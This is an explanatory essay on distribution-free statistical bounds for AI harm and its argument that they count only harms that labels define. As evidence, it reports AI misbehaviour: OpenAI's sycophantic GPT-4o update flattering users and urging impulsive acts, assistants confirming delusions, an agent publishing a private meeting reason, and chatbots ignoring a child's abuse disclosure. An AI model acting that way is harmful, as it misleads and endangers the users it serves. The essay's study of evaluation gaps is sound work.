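# Why statistical bounds on harm cover only the harms defined for them

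## What a distribution-free safety bound states and what it takes as given

A distribution-free safety bound is an upper limit on how often a system causes harm, or on how much harm it causes on average. An analyst computes it from a sample of observed cases, and it holds whatever probability distribution those cases follow. Such bounds come from classical statistics and from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Researchers now apply them to language models and AI agents because the bounds don't require a model of the distribution of these systems' outputs, and nobody has a credible one. Each bound concerns an event or a loss that people have defined, so any outcome the definition leaves out counts as harmless, however bad it is.

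### Events, samples and confidence

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. To make harm an event, somebody has to supply a rule, called the harm predicate, that takes the record of a case and returns 1 for harm or 0 for no harm. The outcomes marked 1 make up the harm event, H. The unknown quantity is p, the probability that a new case falls in H.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that handles email, files and bookings for its staff. Reviewers check 3,000 logged tasks against a list of 12 harm categories, including leaks of private data and unauthorised payments. They label a task harmful if it fits any category and "no harm" otherwise. They find no harmful tasks. These 3,000 labelled tasks are the calibration sample, the data from which the company computes its bound.

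Assume for now that the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about another, and that each has the same probability p of being harmful. One task is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n tasks are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean sample of 3,000 would have a probability below one in a trillion, so the company can dismiss that rate. If p were 0.01%, a clean sample would turn up about 74% of the time and would surprise nobody. The analyst picks a cutoff δ, commonly 0.05, below which a clean sample counts as too improbable, and solves (1 − p)^n = δ for p. The largest rate that survives is

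1 − δ^(1/n).

With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.0998%, or about one task in a thousand. A common shortcut is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to public test sets for AI models. If no prompt produces a harmful output, the limit is 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. Reaching a limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995 trials with no harmful output.

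The confidence level 1 − δ, here 95%, describes the procedure. If many companies followed it, each with its own sample, at least 95% of them would compute a limit above their true rate. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular company's rate is below 0.1%, which would depend on what one believed about the assistant beforehand. For samples with some failures, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. One harmful task in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which divides δ between a lower and an upper limit. The zero-count formula is then 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), and the company's upper limit becomes 0.12%.

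### Hoeffding's bound

Harm often comes in degrees, and a 0-or-1 predicate is then too coarse. A loss function gives each case a number, say from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm on the scale. The average loss over the whole distribution is the risk, R, and the average over the sample is R̂. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for n independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

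R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the 3,000 clean tasks, Hoeffding's limit is 2.2%, more than twenty times the zero-failure figure. Both limits are valid. Hoeffding's is wider because it must hold for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1, including the most variable, and it doesn't take into account that the company's losses did not vary at all. Its margin also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the company would need about 1.5 million clean tasks to reach 0.1%.

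### Conformal risk control

The bounds so far measure a system as it stands. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead gives a method for choosing how cautious a system must be to meet a target α for its average loss. The method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as λ rises. The company's assistant, for example, might have a filter that gives each task a risk score and hands high-scoring tasks to a human, with a higher λ lowering the score that triggers a handover. In this example, the loss on task i at setting λ, written L_i(λ), is 1 if the assistant would carry out the task itself with a result in H, and 0 otherwise.

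The loss has to meet two main conditions. It must be bounded, so that it never exceeds some number B (here 1), and it must be monotone, so that raising λ never increases it. The most cautious setting must also satisfy the target, which it does here trivially: when a human does everything, the assistant's loss is zero. There is a technical continuity condition besides. The company then computes the average loss R̂(λ) over the n calibration tasks for every setting and picks the smallest λ for which

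n/(n+1)·R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss if one more task, with the worst possible loss, were added to the sample. For a target of 1% and a sample of 3,000, the rule selects the least cautious setting at which no more than 29 tasks end in labelled harm. In the running example, no task has a harm label, so the rule selects the least cautious setting available for any target of 1/3,001 (0.033%) or higher.

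The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution, which means the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out that averaging several distributions preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence. For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it repeatedly. Early heads are evidence about which coin it is, so the tosses are not independent, but every ordering of the same results is equally probable.

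The proof compares the company's setting with one chosen by a hypothetical analyst who can see the loss curves of all n + 1 tasks, including the new one. The analyst picks the smallest setting λ′ at which the average loss over all of them is at most α. The new task's loss cannot exceed B, so any setting that passes the company's rule would also pass the analyst's test. The company's setting is therefore at least as cautious as λ′, and by monotonicity the new task's loss under it is no larger than at λ′. The order of the n + 1 curves does not affect λ′, and exchangeability makes the new task equally likely to be any one of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α by construction. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

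The bound applies to an average over both the draw of the calibration sample and the new task. A company with an unlucky sample may operate above α for as long as it keeps the setting that this sample produced. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of the splits must have come out above 10% (some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images). The 0.033% above is therefore no improvement on the earlier 0.1%, because the 0.033% limits an average over samples that the company might have drawn, while the 0.1% holds with 95% confidence for the system it has. Neither figure limits harm to any particular group, since an overall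 rate of 1% is compatible with 10% in a tenth of the tasks and none in the rest.

Monotonicity rules out cases where more caution causes more harm, as when an assistant may miss a deadline because it asks for confirmation at every step. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can force very cautious settings. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, restrict the choice to a grid of m settings and show that the risk then exceeds the target by an amount of order √(log m / n). *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead replaces monotonicity with algorithmic stability, which means roughly that adding one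 more case makes little difference to the result.

### What "distribution-free" removes and what it leaves

Because the bound is "distribution-free", the company does not need to know whether harm clusters in rare kinds of task, whether the losses have a long tail, or how the model inside the assistant produces its outputs. The filter's risk scores do not need to be accurate either; bad scores make the system needlessly cautious but do not break the guarantee. The guarantee still depends on the sampling condition, the loss function and the labels.

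Small departures from the sampling condition can make the bound useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the calibration cases and the new case come from different distributions, the limit on expected loss rises from α to α plus B times a sum with one term per calibration case. Each term is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. If B = 1 and the distance is 0.001 for each of 3,000 tasks, the limit rises by 3, which makes it uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The actual increase in expected loss may be far smaller than this worst case, but the calibration data cannot show whether it is. Kaur makes the same point without a metric. Harm may be concentrated in inputs that almost never appear in tests but that users enter constantly, so a clean test places no limit on harm in use unless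 one assumes some link between test inputs and user inputs.

Independence can fail within the sample too. If the 3,000 tasks came in groups of ten similar ones with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the standard correction that Kaur describes would reduce them to the equivalent of about 1,580 independent tasks, and the company's limit would be about 0.19%. Kaur warns that putting this reduced count into the binomial formula is only a first approximation. A bound also applies only to the model settings at which it was computed. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to one prompt, they found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

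A mistake in the loss or the labels need not violate any assumption, because the theorems take the numbers L_i as given. If reviewers overlook a kind of harm, and would overlook it in the new task too, the resulting zeros are as exchangeable as correct labels would have been. The bound on labelled harm is still valid, but it does not cover the overlooked harm. A question-answering experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues has a mild case of this in the opposite direction, where a correct answer can lose marks because it does not match the reference answer. They treat this as part of the randomness in the task, which is mathematically proper but means that the controlled quantity is disagreement with the reference rather than error.

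Kaur states that the scoring rule defines the event being counted and therefore the rate, so a stricter judge who flags borderline outputs produces a higher rate from the same model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures this dependence using 90 prompts and 9,000 generated responses per model. Its broader definitions of failure included gibberish, failures to refuse, or both. Changing the definition altered the models' failure rates relative to one another, so it can change which model looks safer and by how much.

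The definition of harm also includes the unit being counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, with five responses sampled per prompt, the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users would encounter the rate per response, but Kaur cannot calculate it because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. All the formulas above apply to one predicate and one kind of unit, though wider bounds can cover many predicates at once.

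### What current methods count as harm

Nazeri and colleagues leave the definition of harm almost entirely open. They call the harm predicate a "safety oracle" and require only that it return 0 or 1 for a submitted text. The oracle may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and the mathematics and the form of the guarantee are the same for each. They add one structural condition, that a response which has become harmful stays harmful however it continues. A model that quotes a dangerous instruction therefore fails even if it then explains why nobody should follow it.

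*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method for deciding who should receive a treatment. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, and 1 is better. The paper counts a person as harmed if the method treats them and Y(1) < Y(0), meaning that they end at 0 but would have ended at 1 without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method uses conservative observable proxies and treats a person only when a statistical test gives strong enough evidence against harm.

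They apply this method to an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a GPT model. The model tried to argue some of them out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the others. The outcome is 1 if the person's belief score afterwards is below 50. With a target harm rate of 2.5%, treating all 667 people in the test group gave an estimated rate of 3.92%. Two variants of the method treated 605 and 615 of them, at estimated rates of 2.47% and 2.07%. These results are impressive, but the event they cover is narrow. Someone who would have scored 60 after the neutral conversation and scores 95 after the persuasive one is not counted as harmed under this definition, because both scores are above the cutoff. The outcome also does not measure distress or a new false belief about another subject.

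In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the user chooses what to guard against. The method routes each request between a "Primary" model, which is cheap or maximally helpful, and a more conservative "Guardian", which may be a model or a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for handing a request to the Guardian. The loss is how far the best option on the Primary's shortlist of acceptable options falls short of the best option available, as scored by the Guardian. One of the two guardrail metrics tested is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There, a case counts as a loss only if the Guardian answers correctly and the Primary's shortlist omits that answer. The Guardian was right on about 83% of the questions, so the other 17% add nothing to the loss, whatever answer the user receives. A target of 10% therefore means at most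 ten percentage points less accuracy than the Guardian alone would give.

The harmlessness test used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators rated the severity of harm in each of two replies to a prompt, from 0 to 3. The reported loss is the chosen reply's severity minus the safer reply's severity. Choosing a reply of severity 2 over one of severity 3 therefore gives a loss of zero, although a reader might well call the chosen reply harmful. In both tests, the guarantee is relative to a reference that may itself be poor.

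*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The bound holds whenever the developer decides to stop testing, whereas the zero-failure formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance. The method takes two functions as given. The first returns 1 if an output contains a failure, and the second returns 1 if that failure differs from all earlier ones. The method bounds the probability that their product is 1. A developer doesn't have to list the kinds of failure beforehand, which is an advantage over a fixed scheme of categories. But if the first function returns 0 for an output, the product is 0, so the output does not count as a new failure however novel it is.

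### Targets out of reach without abstention

A valid procedure may also be unable to meet the target at a useful level of service. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when this happens for systems that may abstain, which means withholding an answer when confidence is low. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α the target for the answers it does give, and M the largest loss that can occur. If the system answers a fraction a of its inputs, the answered part contributes at most αa to μ and the withheld part at most M(1 − a). So μ cannot exceed αa + M(1 − a), and rearranging gives a minimum rate of abstention:

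1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α), whenever μ > α.

A larger sample or a sharper inequality cannot reduce the minimum share of outputs a model must withhold to meet a target loss. On a standard task of picking out names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had a base loss of 0.24, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a target of 0.10. A model with 3 billion parameters had a base loss of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6% to meet the same target.

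Kotte then tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. A Hoeffding bound certified 51, a bound that accounts for variance certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80. Most of the failures were on tasks where the base loss was well above the target. When Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, 14 of 16 trials missed the target.

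No such floor applies to the company's assistant, because its labelled base rate is zero. But μ is an average of whatever loss the evaluator has chosen. Kotte scores question answering by exact match, so a correct answer in different words counts as a complete error. A less strict loss would lower both μ and the abstention the formula requires, without any change in the model's answers.

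## The argument that unnamed harms are never counted

A system can also do harm that leaves its measured loss unchanged. The argument for this runs as follows.

1. A probability attaches to an event, so a bound on the probability of harm needs a harm event, H.
2. The data reach the bound only through labels.
3. A case that fits no harm category receives the default label, "no harm".
4. The bound therefore limits the probability of H. It does not limit the probability of D, the set of all outcomes that well-informed people would call harmful, whether or not anyone has defined them.

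### From outcome to label

A statistical bound on harm needs a specified event, even when researchers try to avoid defining harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes an AI system that only makes predictions, with a guardrail that withholds any prediction whose release would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount. The paper assumes no particular mathematical definition of harm, but its theorems still require a "designer-specified event", H. It calls the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leaves it open. It adds that H does not have to be perfect, which is true in the sense that the theorems hold for whatever event the designers pick. But the guardrail lets through predictions that raise the odds of some other harm without raising the odds of H.

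Two steps turn what happens in the world into the number that enters a formula. In the running example, the company's software turns an outcome, ω, into a record, r = g(ω). The record of an email contains its text and address but not what the reader did next. A reviewer then gives the record a label, h(r), of 0 or 1. H is the set of outcomes for which h(g(ω)) = 1.

Suppose two employees ask the assistant to draft a complaint about unsafe equipment. One gets a clear letter, but the other gets a letter so softened that the manager sees no reason to act, and the equipment stays in use. If none of the company's 12 categories covers a weakened complaint, both tasks get the label 0. Swapping one for the other would therefore not change the result of the zero-failure formula or Hoeffding's bound.

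Richer losses don't change this, because the bounds still use only the numbers assigned during labelling. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to whole runs of an AI agent, and computes its "declared" loss from a finite set of harm categories fixed before calibration.

An analyst who sees only a 0-or-1 label can tell only whether an outcome is in H. If the company stored a separate yes or no for each of its 12 categories, each task would have 2^12 = 4,096 possible results. The outcome space would still be closed, in the sense that the list of results is fixed in advance and every actual outcome has to be recorded as one of them. The weakened complaint and the clear one would both be recorded as 12 noes.

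Decision theorists have a related dispute about whether a fixed set of possible states can represent a person who is unaware of some possibility. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) reports a theorem that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini published in 1998. According to the theorem, if three axioms about awareness hold and a person knows whatever is true in every state, then the person in a standard model "is never unaware of anything". *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) replies that the theorem is valid but not general enough to rule out every standard model, because two important notions of awareness may not satisfy its assumptions. The argument about labels does not depend on the theorem, because even if the set of outcomes contained every harm that will ever occur, a reviewer with two labels would still sort them into two groups.

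### What the default label does

The default is usually implicit, but da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) state it explicitly in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Their classifier scores a text separately for each of seven harm categories, and a category "fires" when its score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the user changes it. If no category fires, the classifier outputs the word "safe", which their notation represents as a vector of seven zeros. They reasonably left elections and disinformation out of the first version because the corresponding part of the public standard they followed was still unstable. As a result, a false claim about polling dates would be labelled "safe" unless it triggered one of the seven categories.

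Human reviewers can work under a similar rule. *AILuminate* (2025) presents a benchmark of 12 hazard categories, developed by MLCommons, an organisation that creates shared tests for AI systems. Annotators are instructed to judge replies strictly by the written policy, not their own views. They tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign, the paper notes, though they should flag cases they can't decide. For medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, they check whether a reply gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose and tells the reader to consult a doctor is therefore acceptable under that category, and an annotator who knows the dose is dangerous has no way to record this.

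A harm may also be missing from many schemes at once. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policies, looking for one that covers a child telling a chatbot about harm by another person. In their example, a child asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Thirty of the definitions were too vague to code. Of the other 144, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own state or the effect on the user, and none covers the child's disclosure. One benchmark, built with more than 30 child-safety experts, has a category named "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition is about what the model must not say.

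Egal and Taskin then wrote five test messages of this sort and submitted them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. Five invented messages can't establish how often chatbots miss real disclosures, and Egal and Taskin scored the replies themselves. The audit of definitions is stronger evidence, and it is the part relevant to statistical bounds. With most of these schemes as the harm predicate, an evaluator calculating a bound would count zero harms in a thousand replies that helped with the homework and ignored the arm.

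### The term that labels cannot determine

The relation between the two probabilities follows from splitting D into the part inside H and the part outside it. These parts don't overlap, so

P(D) = P(D and H) + P(D and not H).

The first part cannot be more probable than H itself, which gives

P(D) ≤ P(H) + P(D and not H).

The company's sample limits P(H) to 0.1% with 95% confidence. Turning this into a limit on P(D) requires a value for the last term, the probability of an unnamed harm. That value cannot be estimated from the labels, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds proves.

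In both worlds, 2% of tasks are requests to draft a complaint, and no task falls under any of the 12 categories. In world A, the assistant drafts every complaint well and does no harm of any kind, so P(D) = 0. In world B, it weakens every complaint until it is useless, so P(D) = 2%. In both worlds, a reviewer labels every task 0, so the company receives 3,000 zeros and computes the same limit of 0.1%. The true rate of harm in world B is 20 times that limit.

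The harm in world B goes uncounted even though it is common enough to appear in the sample. The company should expect 60 weakened complaints among its 3,000 tasks, so reviewers almost certainly read dozens of them. The probability that the sample contains none is less than one in 10^26.

The result doesn't depend on a clean sample or a particular formula. Let p be the probability of H, and let U be any upper limit on P(D) that an analyst computes from the labels alone. A distribution-free limit has to hold in every world, including the extreme world C, where every task outside H involves an unnamed harm and P(D) is therefore 1. To hold there with 95% confidence, U has to reach 1 in at least 95% of samples. But U depends only on the labels, which have the same distribution in every world with the same p. So U also reaches 1 in at least 95% of samples from a world with that p and no unnamed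 harm. Labels can therefore support only the useless distribution-free limit of 100% on P(D). Adding the filter's risk scores doesn't help, because they too can have the same distribution in all these worlds.

The proof requires only one kind of harmful outcome that the scheme would label "no harm". It does not show that such outcomes are common in practice, and the company may well be in world A. The 3,000 zeros are not evidence for either world, since they are equally probable in both.

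A larger sample does not help. With 3 million clean tasks, the limit on H would fall to about one in a million. In world B the company would then have about 60,000 weakened complaints in its files, still 2% of tasks. The true rate of harm would be 20,000 times the company's limit instead of 20 times. More data bring the limit closer to P(H), which is zero in this world.

Information from outside the labels can help. If specialists re-read 300 randomly chosen tasks without using the categories and found nothing wrong, the zero-failure formula would give a limit of about 1% on anything they would recognise as harm. This limit is weaker than 0.1% but covers more kinds of harm. The company would then have a better definition of harm, but the same proof would show that harms the specialists miss are still not counted.

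### Whether harms must be listed one by one

A harm can have a usable probability before anybody has put it on a list. The argument above is consistent with this, because it assumes only that some rule has to decide each case and some default has to apply when the rule finds nothing.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the strong thesis that unnamed harms are never counted. It argues that people cannot even list the catastrophic events that advanced AI might cause. This goes further than what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. The paper contrasts AI with drug regulation. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Medicine took over a century to build the vocabularies and reporting systems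 that make such harms countable.

They also argue, citing the probability theorist Patrick Billingsley, that a probability measure presupposes countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events in a sequence add up to the probability that one of them occurs. They take this rule to require events that people can articulate, and to fail if nobody can enumerate the possible outcomes or describe them precisely enough. In a footnote, they concede that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, reject this foundation.

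The point about drug regulation is good, but the mathematical claim is too strong if it means that each outcome needs its own entry. One short description can cover infinitely many outcomes. Nobody can list the numbers between 0 and 1, but a number drawn uniformly from that interval has exactly a 0.1% chance of exceeding 0.999. Carpenter and colleagues use such a description themselves when they divide possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. Finding evidence about the last class remains difficult.

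In probability theory, the complement of an event, meaning every outcome outside it, is also an event. The company could therefore describe acceptable tasks and count everything else as harm. A task might be acceptable only if a reviewer confirms that the assistant did what the employee asked and changed nothing else. This rule would count harms that nobody had thought of, but it would also produce many false alarms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes another way to avoid listing every harm. Designers can state H in ordinary language, and the system can consider several readings of the statement, so that a hazardous reading makes it more cautious. A phrase such as "serious injury to a person" covers injuries caused in ways that no designer foresaw.

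Risk analysts faced this problem long before language models. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Critics of a major study of nuclear reactor safety had objected that no finite list can cover the infinitely many possible scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for all scenarios not otherwise on the list, which makes the list logically complete. The analyst then estimates the probability of this "other" category and uses Bayes' theorem to update the estimate on the evidence. The evidence they cite is that no such scenario had occurred in all the years that reactors had operated.

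Suppose unlisted accidents occur at a constant yearly rate and the analyst starts with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. After T reactor-years without an unlisted accident, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/T. For 1,000 reactor-years, this limit is 0.3% a year. The "rule of three" for clean samples has the same form. An event defined only as "something else" can therefore have a numerical limit, which is enough to refute the strong thesis.

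However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kaplan and Garrick explain that the count for the "other" category is zero because they would have added any such scenario to the list if it had occurred. But then the count would be zero whatever happened, even if a new kind of accident appeared every ten years and analysts added each one to the list. A fair count would include every accident that was added to the list after it happened. Kaplan and Garrick also assume that people notice an unlisted scenario when it happens, which is plausible for a burst pipe in a reactor but much less so for a complaint that a manager never took seriously.

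People who label AI outputs have also used an "other" category to record harms before anyone had defined a category for them. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset for training safety classifiers, with 12 core risk categories and 9 finer ones. If a hazard fitted no predefined category, annotators could choose "Other" and then either pick from a set of further candidates or describe the hazard in their own words. The developers later worked these descriptions into the finer categories.

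If the company added "any other harm" as a 13th category, a reviewer who understood what had happened to the complaints in world B could mark them as harmful. With 60 harmful tasks in 3,000, the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, which is above the true rate of 2%. A reviewer who saw only a polite, well-written letter would still choose "no harm", and the limit would stay at 0.1%. The two-worlds proof therefore still holds for any harm that the written rule doesn't cover and the reviewer doesn't recognise.

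### Whether the argument is trivial

All measurement is limited in this way, so the argument may seem too obvious to need a proof. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature and not comfort. An engineer who reads the company's 0.1% as "the rate of outcomes in our 12 categories, as our reviewers apply them" has made no mistake. The argument matters when somebody reads the same figure as the rate of harm, and there are reasons to expect that people will.

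Jin and Egami use the established term "harm rate" for the probability of the narrow event their guarantee covers. Someone who sees only "harm rate below 2.5%" in a summary would naturally take it to cover every kind of harm.

*AILuminate* shows how a narrow measurement can become the basis for a broad decision. Its hazard taxonomy covers hazardous content in replies and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The document lists bias, environmental impact, inaccurate medical advice and attacks by expert users among the things the benchmark does not test. Yet the benchmark condenses its results into a single grade, meant to help non-technical users with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" The top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of replies violate the policy, or 12 replies in a test of 12,000 prompts. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent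 approach to safer AI* tells organisations that they can immediately use these "safety grades" in their decisions. But whether to release a system depends on D, and the grade measures only H. The document acknowledges this difference, but a buyer who sees only the grade will not learn of it.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, sometimes make claims about D directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes code for a company called RobotCorp, and claims that harms arising without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The argument divides this allowance equally between harms from scheming by the AI and harms from mistakes. It needs no list of harms to do this, because the second branch includes every harm that involves neither malice nor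 scheming. But if RobotCorp relied on clean test cases as evidence for either branch, it would need about 120,000 of them to support a limit of 1 in 40,000 with 95% confidence, and they would support it only for harms that the labellers could recognise. Unnamed harm at the rate of world B would be 400 times the whole allowance.

A reader can reasonably treat a bound on H as a bound on D when there are independent grounds to think the unnamed remainder is small. If a contract defines harm as a payment to the wrong account, there is no remainder under that contract. A long record of investigation can also provide such grounds, as with liver damage from drugs. How small the remainder must be depends on the bound. A reader can ignore unnamed harm of 0.05% if the bound on H is 10%. If a larger sample lowers that bound to 0.01%, the same unnamed harm is five times the bound.

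## How harms are lost in the record, the categories and the judging

A harmful task can get the label "no harm" for three reasons. The company may not have stored the facts that would reveal the harm. It may have stored them but have no category for what they describe. Or it may have a suitable category, but the reviewer misjudges the case. All three add to P(D and not H), the term that labels alone cannot determine. Statistical methods can correct for misjudged cases if some better labels are available, but they can't supply missing facts or categories.

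### Facts missing from the record

In the running example, the company stores the emails its assistant drafts but not what happens after they are sent. Even if the company had a category for ineffective complaint emails, a reviewer would have to guess from the wording which ones had failed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude in December 2025 to find out how often an assistant leads people to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that go against their values. A transcript seldom contains a person's values or what the person did afterwards, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to such an outcome. Severe potential for false beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or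 about one in 1,300.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who came back and regretted sending a message that the assistant had written. They found such distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.021%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only sampling error. Someone who regrets a message and never tells the assistant does not show up in the data, so they consider their figure a likely lower bound. If only one in ten people who regretted a message came back to say so, the true rate would be about 0.18%, far above the interval.

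The study also had a measurable loss. A cheap model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger model rated the rest. Comparison with human labels showed that the screen discarded a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs. Human labellers could find these because the evidence was in the transcripts, but they could not have found regrets that users kept to themselves.

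Even an unaltered log may omit details that a bound depends on. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the highest rate of harm they had to allow for when certifying a change to an agent rose up to 2.5-fold if the logs did not record the step at which harm occurred.

A fuller record can reveal a harm. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on ordinary office requests in simulated workplaces. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting with an employee about her poor quality scores. The agent can invite the right people to the right room and still publish the reason in a calendar that the whole company reads. The evaluator can check the calendar entry because it receives the agent's actions and the final state of the workspace along with the reply. A log of the reply alone would show only a message about a successful booking. Such complete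 records are possible because the workplace is simulated. In a real company, part of the harm would happen in conversations among colleagues that no software stores.

The company can make up for a thin record only by collecting new facts. For example, it could choose 300 tasks at random and ask the employees a month later what came of them. If everyone answered and nobody reported harm, the limit would be about 1% of tasks, as with the specialists' re-reading, but it would cover the harm that employees notice and report.

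### Harms without a category

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that came before the release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people use and rate two versions. Experts inside the company also talked to the model. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed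 to like the update, but some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

None of the tests in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, so the results were good even though a few people were uneasy. OpenAI relied on the results, and has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the written description of how its models should behave, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process, and its tests did not cover sycophancy. A statistical bound leaves out any harm that the tests don't count, even if people already know about it. If OpenAI had computed a bound from its existing safety tests, it could have been just as low for the sycophantic version as for the one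 before it.

User ratings were a poor substitute for the missing test. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback data for a different assistant, Claude, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval ratings can therefore improve as this sort of harm becomes more common.

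The experts' unease was the only evidence from outside the existing measures, and it had no agreed weight in the decision. In response, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on such qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and their results can be used to calculate a bound on sycophancy. The commitment to act on qualitative signals can't provide a bound, but it lets the company act on a problem before anyone has built a test for it.

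In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It ran them on a model it had released in August, before the tests existed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model gave an acceptable response in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases, its lowest scores in a table of 13 categories. A version released in October scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

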